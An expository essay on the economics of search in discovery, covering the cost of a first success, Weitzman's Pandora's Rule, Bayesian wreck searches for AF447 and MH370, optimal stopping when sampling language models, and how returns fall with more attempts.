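# Search costs and the returns to cognitive effort in discovery

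## What does it mean to treat discovery as a search?

Search costs are the time, money or computation that a searcher spends to find something whose location or form is unknown. Economists study them in markets, such as when a shopper compares prices or a worker looks for a job. It makes sense to keep looking as long as the expected benefit of one more look exceeds its search cost. The same reasoning applies to discovery. A chemist looking for a new drug and a mathematician looking for a proof both face many possibilities, nearly all of them useless. They can try more of them, or think more about which ones to try. The return to cognitive effort is the gain in results from an added unit of thinking, by a person or a machine. A few quantities determine whether this return exceeds the gain from trying more possibilities.

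Hills, Todd and colleagues, in *Exploration versus exploitation in space, mind, and society* (2015), define search as seeking a goal under uncertainty, with examples ranging from lost keys to cures for disease. In a search for lost keys, every place in the house where they could be is a *candidate*, and together these places make up the *search space*. Looking in one place is a *test*, and the half-minute it takes is the *test cost*. The *hit rate* is the share of tested candidates that succeed. Someone who opens every drawer in order, with no effort spent on choosing, is using *brute force*. Most people check the pockets of yesterday's coat first. This is a *heuristic*, a rule or learned judgement about which candidates to try first or skip. An *evaluator* is whatever scores candidates before the final result is known. Here it is the searcher's memory, which makes the coat seem a likelier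 place than the freezer.

The same terms apply to drug research, where the numbers are much larger. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, split innovation into prediction and testing, using the example of a search for a small molecule that binds to a target protein. If a chemist can include or leave out each of N molecular elements, the search space holds 2^N compounds, which is already more than a billion at N = 30. The evaluator is a predictive model that assigns each compound a probability of success. It may be a theory, a chemist's intuition or an AI system. The test is a laboratory experiment. Hit rates can be very low. *Computational Methods in Cooperation with Experimental Approaches to Design Protein Tyrosine Phosphatase*, a review of work on a diabetes-related enzyme, describes a laboratory screen of 400,000 compounds by Doman and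 colleagues that produced 85 hits, or about 1 in 4,700.

In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, took up Plato's old puzzle of why anyone who knows what they want would need to search for it. They define a problem as a test for solutions together with a generator of candidates. A person can recognise a solution without knowing how to build one. Any chess player can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that produces only winning moves, so players generate plausible moves and judge them.

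The definition presupposes a search space, and choosing that space can take most of the effort. Newell and Simon give the example of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, where the problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. One could try every arrangement, or notice that the missing corners have the same colour while every domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists. This argument makes it unnecessary to try any arrangements, although Newell and Simon concede that it may only move the search into a space of possible ways to represent the problem.

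### The price of a first success

Suppose each test costs c and succeeds with probability p. Let E be the expected cost of a first success. The searcher incurs c for the first test. If it fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, she faces the same expected cost E again. Therefore E = c + (1 − p)E, and so E = c/p.

Suppose the hit rate p is 1/1,000 and the cost per test c is $10. That hit rate is the top of the 0.01% to 0.1% range that *Identification of Anti-SARS-CoV-2 Compounds from Food Using QSAR-Based Virtual Screening* (2021) gives for high-throughput screening, the mass testing of compounds. Brute force then costs $10,000 on average, but the cost varies widely. Half of all such searches succeed within 693 tests, but 37% have found nothing after 1,000, and a 95% chance of success requires budgeting for about 3,000 tests, or $30,000.

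If she thinks before she tests, at a cost of k per tested candidate, and this multiplies the hit rate by m, the expected cost of a success becomes (c + k)/(mp). That is less than c/p exactly when k < (m − 1)c. This limit on k depends on how much the thinking improves the hit rate and how much a test costs, but not on the original hit rate. If thinking triples the hit rate and a test costs $10, up to $20 of thought per candidate is worth paying for. If a test costs one cent, the limit is two cents.

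| Thought per tested candidate | Hit rate | Average cost of a success, tests at $10 | Average cost of a success, tests at $0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 |
| $0.01 | 3 in 1,000 | $3,337 | $6.67 |
| $5 | 3 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $1,670 |
| $20 | 3 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $6,670 |

Spending $5 on thinking halves the total cost when tests cost $10 each but multiplies it by 167 when they cost a cent, though the thinking is equally good in both cases. Even perfect foresight, which would make every test a success, is worth at most $9.99 per candidate when tests cost a cent, compared with $9,990 when they cost $10. Cheap tests therefore favour brute force, whatever the quality of the thinking.

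The k in the formula has to cover all the thinking behind one test, including thinking about candidates the searcher rejects. Suppose a heuristic triples the hit rate by discarding two-thirds of the candidates, all of them duds. The searcher must then score three candidates for every one tested. At $10 a test, the heuristic breaks even when scoring a candidate costs about $6.67.

Nothing guarantees that m exceeds 1. Newell and Simon pointed out that if solutions were scattered entirely at random, no system could show more intelligence than another in finding them, though one might have better luck. For thought to help, the space must contain some pattern, and the searcher must be able to detect it and change what she tries next in response. Fields differ in how far they meet these conditions. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) treats AI as a tool for better search over combinations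 and finds that its returns differ between data-rich biology and physics, where anomalies are sparse.

Much of the thinking behind a search is done once and used in many tests. Suppose a firm spends F training a predictive model that costs almost nothing to run. Over n tests, the model adds F/n to the cost of each, so it saves money when n exceeds F/((m − 1)c), where c is the cost of a test and m is the factor by which the model multiplies the hit rate. At $10 a test, a $100,000 model that raises the hit rate from 0.1% to 0.3% breaks even after 5,000 tests, which yield about 15 discoveries. At one cent a test, it needs five million tests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, distinguished one-time from repeated effort in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), using the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which its programmers designed once but which has to compute every game separately.

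F is easy to leave out. The profit formula of Agrawal and colleagues subtracts the cost of tests but takes the predictive model as given, so a firm would still have to subtract the price of building a better model from the value the formula gives for having one. F is also hard to spread across searches when the goal is a better searcher, as in AI research done by AI, because each success could raise m for the next search.

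### Selection measured in bits

Yudkowsky also proposed measuring in bits how much selection a search has done. The measure starts with the fraction of all candidates that rank at least as high in preference as the one found. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of that fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the fraction is 1/4 and the selection is 2 bits. Each bit halves the remaining candidates, in this case from eight to four to two. A one-in-a-million result comes to 19.9 bits.

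At a hit rate of 1 in 1,000, finding a hit takes about 10 bits of information. A heuristic that triples the hit rate supplies about 1.6 bits and leaves 8.4 for testing. Each additional bit left to testing doubles the expected number of tests, so each bit supplied by thinking halves the remaining cost of testing. In the $10 example, the first bit from thinking saves $5,000, the second $2,500 and the third $1,250. A searcher who can buy these bits at a steady price should therefore buy several, then stop when the next would cost more than it saves.

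The measure has known weaknesses. It needs a baseline, and *How to measure optimisation power* raises the question of what "a million random tries" means. A chemist who draws at random from a shelf of existing drugs needs far fewer bits to reach a given compound than one who draws from all possible molecules. Bits also measure rarity, which can differ greatly from difficulty. In the comments on a later essay by Yudkowsky, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a reader proposed the task of writing ten million binary digits with no two neighbours the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce one. Writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song counts for fewer bits and is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the reader had seen the short program without noticing any effort, and that the first task would be harder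 for someone trying sequences blindly with only a pass or a fail to go on. He is right about that, but his reply implies that a count of bits measures the effort of blind search and doesn't tell us how much effort a searcher who has spotted the pattern would need.

So bits have to be weighed against the resources used to get them. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that dividing one by the other makes little sense, and had suggested a production function, which gives output as a function of inputs. Yudkowsky agreed that division was naive. One mind might get 40 bits from a trillion arithmetic operations and a second mind 80 bits from two trillion, and their ratios would be the same. But under blind trial, the extra 40 bits would take 2^40, or about a trillion, times as many tries, and the second mind got them with only twice the computation. Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle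 for ranking searchers by what they achieve with the same resources, rather than giving each a single score.

### Total computation and elapsed time

Total computation is all the work that a search uses. Elapsed time is how long the searcher waits for the answer. When tests are independent, she can shorten the wait at little extra cost by running many at once. Suppose the $10 test takes a day. If she runs one test at a time, the average search lasts 1,000 days and costs $10,000. If she runs 100 a day, it lasts ten and a half days, and the average cost rises to about $10,500 because some tests in the final batch are unnecessary. If she runs 3,000 tests in a single day, she pays $30,000 for a 95% chance of an answer by that evening.

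Agrawal and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for laboratories. Testing in parallel is faster, but the laboratory gives up the chance to stop at the first success. The researchers also show that faster tests help sequential testing more than parallel testing, so they expect research to settle into either many slow tests at once or fast tests one after another.

Some work can't be done in parallel. Newell and Simon give the example of solving AX + B = CX + D for X. A thousand people could guess values of X at the same time and check them. A student who knows algebra collects the terms in X on one side and the constants on the other, then divides by A − C. This takes a fraction of the total work, but she can't divide until she has collected the terms. Similarly, a chemist who uses each experiment to choose the next has to wait for each to finish. Engineers call the longest chain of steps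 that must wait for one another the critical path. If it takes up a tenth of a job, even a million computers can't cut the elapsed time below a tenth. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that a count of bits doesn't reflect the number of trials, or how many were in series on the critical path.

### What the formula assumes

The c/p formula treats attempts as independent draws with a constant chance of success. The lost-keys example violates this assumption. With twenty equally likely places, the formula gives an average of twenty looks, but the true average is ten and a half because each failed look eliminates a place. A searcher in a vast chemical space never runs out of candidates, but similar molecules tend to succeed or fail together, so the tenth near-copy of a failed compound has worse odds than the first. Agrawal and colleagues build on this correlation because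 a predictive model can learn from it. In their model, the hit rate also falls as the search proceeds, because the innovator starts with the most promising candidate and works down the list until she succeeds or the next test is no longer worth running.

The formula also takes p and m as known, but small samples give poor estimates of both. *CACHE Challenge #1* (2024) describes a search that used two computational methods to pick compounds for testing. Large-scale docking, in which a program fits molecules into a protein's binding site, had a hit rate of about 3.4%. The other method, pharmacophore screening, produced no hits in 24 tests. A method with the same 3.4% hit rate would have about a 0.45 probability of producing no hits in 24 tests, so the paper is right not to rank the two. The problem is worse at lower hit rates. Distinguishing a rate of 3 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000 with any confidence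 takes a few thousand tests, which at $10 each cost more than the average discovery.

Finally, the test has to be reliable. Agrawal and colleagues assume in their main model that no failure ever passes. Suppose instead that a test passes every success but also 1% of failures. If 1 in 1,000 candidates is a success, the test passes about ten failures for every success, and a searcher who stops at the first pass has a 91% chance of having stopped at a failure.

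## Where should a searcher look first, and when should it stop?

The formula c/p applies when every candidate has the same odds of success and all successes are equally good. Candidates usually differ in cost, promise and how long they take to test, and results range from useless to excellent. After each test, the searcher must decide which candidate to test next and whether the best result so far is good enough to stop. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), solved both problems for a simple case by giving each candidate a single number, its reservation price. The idea came from earlier work on searches in which all the options look alike.

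### Identical options

In 1961, the economist George Stigler asked why shops can charge different prices for the same good. His answer was that buyers have to spend effort finding and comparing sellers. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Kleinberg, 2019) dates search theory from this answer. In Stigler's model, the buyer chooses in advance how many sellers to ask, then takes the best offer. In John McCall's 1970 model of job search, the worker decides after each offer whether to wait for another, so a good early offer can end the search.

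Suppose an offer is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100, and seeing one costs $2. If the best offer so far is worth z, the next one beats it with probability (100 − z)/100, and when it does, the average improvement is (100 − z)/2. The expected gain from seeing another offer is the product of the two, (100 − z)²/200, which equals $2 at z = 80. The searcher should look again if her best offer is below $80 and stop if it is above. This threshold is called the reservation price, the value of the best offer at which the expected gain from seeing another equals the cost.

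One offer in five exceeds $80, so she needs five draws on average and spends $10. The offer she accepts averages $90, which leaves her $80. A buyer who fixes the number in advance does best with six draws, which cost $12 and produce a best offer of $85.71 on average, leaving $73.71. That buyer would need nine draws to average $90. The searcher who decides as she goes does better because she keeps drawing only until she gets a good offer.

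Cheaper draws make a searcher choosier. At 50 cents a draw, her threshold rises to $90 and she makes ten draws on average. At $8 a draw, it falls to $60 and she makes two and a half. The money she has already spent doesn't affect the threshold, so twenty bad offers in a row shouldn't lower it, as long as she is sure of the range that offers come from.

### Pandora's Rule

Weitzman imagined Pandora facing several closed boxes. Each holds a reward x. She knows its probability distribution but not its value, and the rewards in different boxes are independent. Opening a box costs c, and she learns x only after a delay. Let β be today's value of a dollar that arrives at the end of that delay. At 10% interest per period, β is 1/1.1 for a one-period delay. She may open the boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best reward she has found.

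To find the reservation price of a box, suppose she already holds a reward z, and can either take it now or open this one box first. Opening it costs c and leaves her, after the delay, with the larger of x and z. The two choices are equally good when

z = −c + β·E[max(x, z)],

where E stands for the expected value. The larger of x and z is z plus any excess of x over z, so this is the same as

c = β·E[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − β)z.

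The first term on the right is the expected improvement, discounted for the delay. The second is what she loses by waiting for z. The value of z that solves the equation is the box's reservation price. Without a delay, β is 1 and the equation becomes c = E[max(x − z, 0)], which is the rule for identical options.

Weitzman proved that the best plan, which he called Pandora's Rule, is to open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. A complete plan would normally have to give a next step for every possible sequence of results, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of boxes. Here each reservation price depends on one box alone, so the searcher only has to sort the boxes by reservation price.

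Beyhaghi and Kleinberg explain why the rule works, using an argument that Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl had made for boxes without a delay. By definition, the expected excess of a prize over its box's reservation price equals the cost of opening the box. Paying that cost and keeping the whole prize is therefore worth as much, on average, as opening the box for free and keeping the prize only up to the reservation price. Call this smaller amount the capped prize. No plan can be worth more than the expected value of the highest capped prize. To get that full value, a searcher must take any prize she finds that exceeds its box's reservation price, and must end up with the box whose capped prize is highest. Pandora does both because she opens boxes in descending order of reservation price. A prize above its own box's reservation price is also above that of every box still closed, so she stops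 and takes it. Whenever she stops, no closed box has a reservation price above the capped prize of the box she chooses, so none can hold a higher capped prize.

### A project that looks worse but comes first

Weitzman illustrated the rule with a firm that wants a cheaper way to make a product. The firm can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. The interest rate is 10% per period.

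| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 15 | 20 |
| Time to a result | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 (20% chance) or 0 (80%) |
| Value if the firm develops only this one | 55.45 | 19.67 |
| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |

Alpha costs less, finishes sooner, has a higher expected saving and a higher minimum, and varies less. Yet the firm should develop omega first.

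If the firm starts with alpha and gets 100, it stops. If it gets 55, it should go on to omega, because that is worth −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55)/1.21 = 56.0, slightly more than 55. Starting with alpha is therefore worth −15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 56.0)/1.1 = 55.9. If the firm starts with omega, it stops after a success and develops alpha after a failure. Starting with omega is therefore worth −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55.45)/1.21 = 56.3.

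The reservation prices lead to the same order without any comparison of plans. For omega, suppose z lies between 0 and 240, so that only the 240 would improve on it. Then

20 = 0.2(240 − z)/1.21 − (1 − 1/1.21)z.

Multiplying by 1.21 gives 24.2 = 48 − 0.2z − 0.21z, so z = 23.8/0.41, or about 58.0. For alpha, suppose z lies between 55 and 100. Then

15 = 0.5(100 − z)/1.1 − (1 − 1/1.1)z.

Multiplying by 1.1 gives 16.5 = 50 − 0.5z − 0.1z, so z = 33.5/0.6, or about 55.8.

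Alpha is attractive mainly because it guarantees 55, which the firm can still get if it tries omega first and omega fails. Omega has a one-in-five chance of making alpha unnecessary, but that helps the firm only if it hasn't already paid for alpha.

The right order adds only 0.4 to a total of 56, though, and it would reverse if omega cost 21 instead of 20 or had a 19% chance of success instead of 20%. No firm knows such figures that precisely, but when two reservation prices are this close, choosing the wrong order costs little.

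Outcomes below the reservation price have no effect on it. If alpha's 55 became 0, alpha alone would be worth 30.5 instead of 55.45, but its reservation price would still be 55.8. Pandora can open a box at any time, so the only reason to open it now is the chance that it ends the search. A wider spread at the top raises the reservation price. If omega offered a 10% chance of 480 instead of a 20% chance of 240, its average would be the same, but its reservation price would rise to about 76.8. Weitzman concluded that a searcher should look early at options with a low probability of a high payoff, even though they are less likely to be the ones she ends up choosing.

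Many searches have only two outcomes, a success worth R with probability p or nothing. Without a delay, the equation then gives z = R − c/p. As in the previous section, c/p is the expected cost of a first success, so a box is worth opening only if its prize exceeds that cost. If all the prizes are equal, R doesn't affect the order, and the searcher should first open the box with the highest probability of success per dollar, p/c. Suppose a chemist needs one working compound and can run a $50 test with a 10% chance of success or a $2 test with a 1% chance. The values of c/p are $500 and $200, so the $2 test should come first even though it is less likely to succeed.

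### Looking for a lost object

A lost object is worth the same wherever it turns up. Its possible locations aren't independent, since it can be in only one of them, but it is still best to search them in order of probability per unit of time or effort, highest first. Suppose someone's keys have a 30% chance of being in a coat, which takes half a minute to check, and a 40% chance of being in the garage, which takes ten minutes. Checking the coat first has a 30% chance of avoiding the ten-minute garage search, which saves 3 minutes on average. That makes the coat the better place to start, because checking the garage first saves an average of only 0.2 minutes (40% of half a minute).

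This assumes that looking in the right place always finds the object. At sea it often doesn't, so a searcher has to decide how long to stay in one area before moving to another. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician who worked on the US Navy's search problems in the Second World War, gave the standard formula. A ship that moves at speed v and can detect an object within a strip of width W sweeps an area of Wvt in time t. If the object is somewhere in a region of area A, and the sweeps overlap at random, the chance of detecting it is

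1 − e^(−Wvt/A).

If the object is there and earlier hours of searching missed it, each further hour has the same chance of finding it. Returns fall because it becomes less likely that the object is there and still unfound.

Suppose a wreck lies in one of two areas of equal size, with a 70% chance of the north and a 30% chance of the south. Ten hours would cover either area once without overlap, but the sweeps overlap at random, so t hours in the right area find the wreck with probability 1 − e^(−t/10). At first, an hour in the north is more than twice as likely to find the wreck as an hour in the south, so all the effort should go there. After 8.5 hours, the chance that the wreck is in the north and has been missed falls from 0.7 to 0.3, which equals the chance that it is in the south. If the searcher still hasn't found it, she should split the remaining time equally. With 20 hours in all,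 she would spend up to 14.2 in the north and 5.8 in the south.

This plan finds the wreck with probability 66.3%, compared with 60.5% for spending all 20 hours in the north and 63.2% for ignoring the odds and splitting the time equally. With an equal split, she would need 21.7 hours to reach 66.3%, so knowing the odds saves her 1.7 hours. The saving is the same for any search longer than 8.5 hours. Better information, such as odds of 99 to 1, would save her 32 hours in a search long enough to reach the less likely area. But if her information were wrong and the true odds were 30 to 70, the 20-hour plan would succeed only 53.4% of the time, well below the 63.2% from an equal split.

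### Two searches for aircraft

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Its last known position and the time of its last message showed that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of that position, a circle of about 17,000 square kilometres. Four searches failed to find it. In the first, aircraft and ships saw no debris for almost six days. Two ships then listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders. Sonar searches followed in August 2009 and in April and May 2010. The 2010 search began in a rectangle that oceanographers had drawn by tracing floating bodies and debris backward along estimated currents. They gave it a 95% chance of containing the wreck.

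In July 2010 the French accident investigator, the BEA, asked a team of analysts to build a new probability map, which Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*. The map combined three scenarios. The first, with a weight of 35%, treated every point in the circle as equally likely. The second, also at 35%, concentrated on the area near the last known position, because nine earlier aircraft that lost control at altitude had all come down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began. The third, at 30%, used a new calculation of how the bodies had drifted.

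The team then represented the map by 75,000 possible locations and updated it for each failed search. If a search had probability d of finding the wreck at a location, they multiplied that location's weight by 1 − d, then rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. They assumed sonar had a 0.9 chance of detecting the wreck, so locations the sonar had covered kept 10% of their weight before rescaling. For the search by listening, they estimated the chance of detection at 0.77, after allowing for beacons that might not have survived the crash, so locations within range kept 23%.

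The team also doubted the beacons and drew a second map that assumed both had failed. The wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map. The 2011 search started near the centre of the circle and found the wreck on 3 April, after one week. The ships listening for the beacons had already passed over the area. A recovered beacon produced no signal when the BEA connected it to a charged battery.

Stone and colleagues, who did the successful analysis, concluded that not using Bayesian methods to plan the 2010 search had delayed the discovery by up to a year. But nobody has shown what a Bayesian map drawn before that search would have looked like, and the 2011 searchers also knew that earlier failed searches had ruled out much of the circle. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, argued that differences in information and beliefs may have mattered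 more than the technique. If the analysts had believed that the listening ships had cleared the area, the same method would have directed them away from the wreck. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), Stone agreed that the method needs careful use, but maintained that this kind of analysis can't incorporate the necessary subjective judgements without Bayesian methods.

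Both points are right. The team's own figures imply a 16% chance that both beacons were dead and a 23% chance of hearing nothing from a wreck within range. So if the wreck was within range, there was about a 70% chance that the silence was due to dead beacons. Bayesian updating allows that inference only if someone has thought to include beacon failure. The case is good evidence that careful thought about old data can be worth more than another season at sea, but we can't infer from one case how often such a map succeeds.

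Searchers for Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people aboard, have had much less information about where to look. Satellite data showed that the plane turned south towards the far southern Indian Ocean, but gave no position like the one that confined Air France 447 to a circle. Malaysia, China and Australia searched about 120,000 square kilometres, seven times the area of that circle, before giving up in January 2017, according to ABC Color's *Familias de desaparecidos en el vuelo MH370 dicen que la búsqueda se reanudará el domingo* (2026). Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, searched again in 2018 and found nothing.

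In 2025 Malaysia agreed to a further search of about 15,000 square kilometres. In June 2026 it extended the contract by a year so that the company could finish the remaining 7,400 (Los Angeles Times, *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families' hopes alive*, 2026). Nobody had found the wreck when families of the victims said the search was resuming on 6 December 2026 (Arab News, *Search for missing MH370 plane resumes, families say*, 2026).

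Ocean Infinity receives $70 million if it finds the wreck and nothing otherwise, so for the company the remaining area is a box with a $70 million prize. If it put the chance of success there at 10%, it could justify spending up to $7 million, or about $940 per square kilometre. A searcher usually stops when another look would cost more than it is likely to gain, but this rule barely applies to the Malaysian government, which pays no search fee if the search fails.

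### Where Pandora's Rule fails

Weitzman acknowledged that his result depends heavily on its assumptions, including that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. Suppose drilling a well costs 12 and has a 10% chance of yielding 100. The expected loss is 2, so Pandora would not drill. Suppose also that a survey costs 1 and shows whether the well will succeed. The survey contains no prize, so its reservation price is negative and Pandora's Rule would reject it too. But a searcher who buys the survey and drills only after a good result makes 0.1 × (100 − 12) − 1 = 7.8 on average. Much of the thinking that goes into a search resembles the survey, because it is valuable only for what it reveals about the candidates.

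Weitzman expected that correlation would make a box more attractive to open early, but saw no simple rule for deciding when. Later economists have modelled particular kinds of correlation. *The Simple Economics of Discovery* (Banchio and Carnehl, 2026) traces one approach to a 2011 paper by Steven Callander. In that paper, options lie along a line and neighbouring ones tend to have similar results, so a searcher who tests one option learns most about those closest to it.

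The rule also assumes that Pandora waits for one result before opening another box. In the alpha and omega example, the firm could start omega now and alpha one period later, so both finish together. This costs 20 now and 15 a period later, and the best result is worth 110 on average after two periods. The plan is worth −20 − 15/1.1 + 110/1.21 = 57.3, which beats the 56.3 of the best sequential plan. The firm sometimes pays for alpha needlessly, but it saves a period of waiting whenever omega fails. A limit on the number of boxes can also change which box should come first. If the firm could run only one project, it should choose alpha, which is worth 55.45 alone against omega's 19.67.

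Pandora must also open a box before she can take what is in it, but a student can accept a university place without visiting, and an employer can hire without an interview. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) gives an example with two schools that each cost 0.25 to visit. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. Their reservation prices are 4 and 2.5, so under Pandora's Rule the student would visit A first. If he can accept a place unseen, he should visit B first. If B is worth 0, he accepts A without a visit, and if B is worth 3, he visits A and takes the better school. This plan is worth 2.625 on average, compared with 2.5625 for starting with A.

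When Doval adds a third school, the student should visit it first, and what he learns there determines whether he should visit A or B next. No fixed ranking can reproduce this plan, and Doval proves that no reservation-price rule is optimal in general. The reservation-price order is still optimal in some special cases, such as when all visits cost the same and the options have the same average value but differ in how spread out their possible values are.

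Simple plans still do fairly well. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg study a searcher who decides at the outset which boxes she will never open, which she will never take unopened, and the order of opening. The best plan of this kind is easy to compute and always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the fully flexible optimum. With two boxes the guarantee is 80%. Results can be much better than these worst cases. In Doval's two-school example, the student who starts with A gets almost 98% of the optimum. In 2019 nobody knew whether a computer could find the best fully flexible plan efficiently. Fu, Li and Liu proved in 2023 that the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method almost certainly doesn't exist. A computer can still efficiently get as close to the optimum as desired.

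### When to stop sampling a language model

Pandora also has to know the distribution of the rewards, and most searchers have to learn it as they go. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, studied this problem for language models. A common way to get a better answer from one is to generate a fixed number N of answers, score them with a second model called a reward model, and keep the best. Stigler's buyer similarly decides in advance how many sellers to ask. Kalayci and colleagues instead treated the answers as identical boxes, each with a cost, so that a program could stop as soon as it had a good enough answer.

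The reservation price for a new question isn't known in advance, because typical scores differ greatly from one question to another. The program therefore estimates the upper tail of the scores from the better half of the answers so far, and uses it to calculate a deliberately high estimate of the reservation price. It stops when the best score so far exceeds that estimate. An overestimate is safer because it leads to more answers, which improve the estimate, whereas an underestimate can end the search before more answers reveal the error.

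Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. They generated 960 answers for each combination and replayed them in 100 random orders. To compare scores across prompts, they converted each score into an estimated chance that a user would accept the answer, treating an answer at the 99th percentile as certain to be accepted. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, adaptive stopping needed 15% to 35% fewer answers than a fixed N of the same average quality, and the saving grew as the target rose. The user set the target directly, so the result measures the benefit of stopping early rather than of calculating a reservation price from costs.

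In a separate test, the cost-based version matched or beat the best fixed N in nearly all cases, without being given that N in advance. When both methods generated the same number of answers on average, adaptive stopping produced the higher-scoring answer more than 54% of the time at most of the cost levels, where 50% would mean no advantage. Adaptive stopping therefore mainly saves computation, and it improves quality slightly. Reward models supplied the scores used both to decide when to stop and to judge which method did better, so the experiment can't show whether people would prefer the adaptive method's answers.

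## How quickly do the returns to more attempts fall?

When a searcher keeps only the best result she has found, each attempt is less likely to help than the one before. Suppose the results are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each of the first n results is equally likely to be the best, so the nth attempt sets a record with probability 1/n, whatever the distribution. The chance is 1% on the hundredth attempt and 0.1% on the thousandth. A searcher can expect about 7.5 records in her first 1,000 attempts and about 2.3 more in the next 9,000.

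The size of each record does depend on the distribution, especially its upper tail, which determines how common very good results are. As x rises, the chance of exceeding x falls at least exponentially in a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one. The standard heavy-tailed example is the Pareto distribution, in which a result exceeds x with probability x^(−β), so a smaller β means a heavier tail. The table gives the average best result for a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a Pareto distribution with β = 2, whose mean is 2.

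| Attempts | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.93 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.19 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.49 | 56.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 9.79 | 177 |

With exponential draws, a new record beats the old one by 1 on average, however high the old one was. The average best result therefore equals the expected number of records, and each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 2.3. With normal draws, the margin shrinks as the record rises. A draw that beats 1.54 does so by 0.43 on average, while one that beats 3.85 does so by only 0.23. With Pareto draws, the margin grows with the record. If β = 2, a new record is on average twice the old one, and a hundred times as many attempts makes the best result ten times as good.

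The normal column has no simple exact formula. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives an integral that a computer can evaluate. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 log log n + 0.942)⁴, where log is the natural logarithm. It agrees with the table to within 0.01.

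### Why thin tails give logarithmic returns

A short proof covers every distribution with a moment-generating function, M(t) = E[e^(tX)], that is finite for some positive t. This condition excludes heavy tails. For any such t,

e^(t·E[max]) ≤ E[e^(t·max)] ≤ E[e^(tX₁) + … + e^(tXₙ)] = n·M(t).

The first step is Jensen's inequality, by which the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. The second holds because the largest of n positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

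E[max] ≤ (log n + log M(t))/t.

With t fixed, only log n changes as the number of attempts, n, increases, so the best result grows at most logarithmically. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, log M(t) is σ²t²/2. The bound is lowest at t = √(2 log n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log n).

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) pairs this upper bound with a lower bound for independent draws, σ√(log n/(π log 2)). Both bounds are multiples of √(log n), so the actual value grows at that rate. At n = 1,000 and σ = 1, the lower bound is 1.78, the upper bound is 3.72, and the actual value is 3.24.

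The proof doesn't assume that attempts are independent, so the limit holds even when they are correlated. But correlation can greatly reduce the returns to more attempts. *The graph alignment problem* (2024) splits equally correlated normal draws into a part they all share and a part unique to each. Only the unique part varies between attempts, so more attempts can improve only that part. If the correlation between any two attempts is 0.5, the best of 1,000 averages √0.5 × 3.24 = 2.29, which a searcher could match with fewer than 60 independent attempts.

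Whether a tail is heavy can also depend on the scale of measurement. The logarithm of a Pareto variable has an exponential distribution. If the profits from inventions follow a Pareto distribution, the returns to more attempts follow a power law when profit is measured in dollars, but are logarithmic when it is measured in powers of ten. A claim that returns are logarithmic therefore means little without a reason to care about the scale used.

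### Choosing with an imperfect evaluator

So far the searcher has always recognised the best candidate. Usually she has only a score, and has to choose on that basis. Let S be the score and Y the outcome that matters, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predictive validity r is the correlation between them. If they are jointly normal, then

Y = rS + √(1 − r²)·ε,

where ε is noise with mean 0 that is independent of the score. A searcher who picks the highest score learns nothing about ε, so the noise in her chosen candidate averages zero. The expected quality of that candidate is therefore r times the expected maximum of n draws.

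With 1,000 attempts, an evaluator with a validity of 0.5 gives an expected result of 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62. Raising the validity to 0.6 gives 1.94. The old evaluator would need an expected maximum of 3.89 to reach 1.94, which takes about 11,700 attempts. The better evaluator therefore improves the result as much as making roughly twelve times as many attempts. If each extra candidate costs a cent to generate and score, the better evaluator saves $107, and if each costs $10, it saves $107,000.

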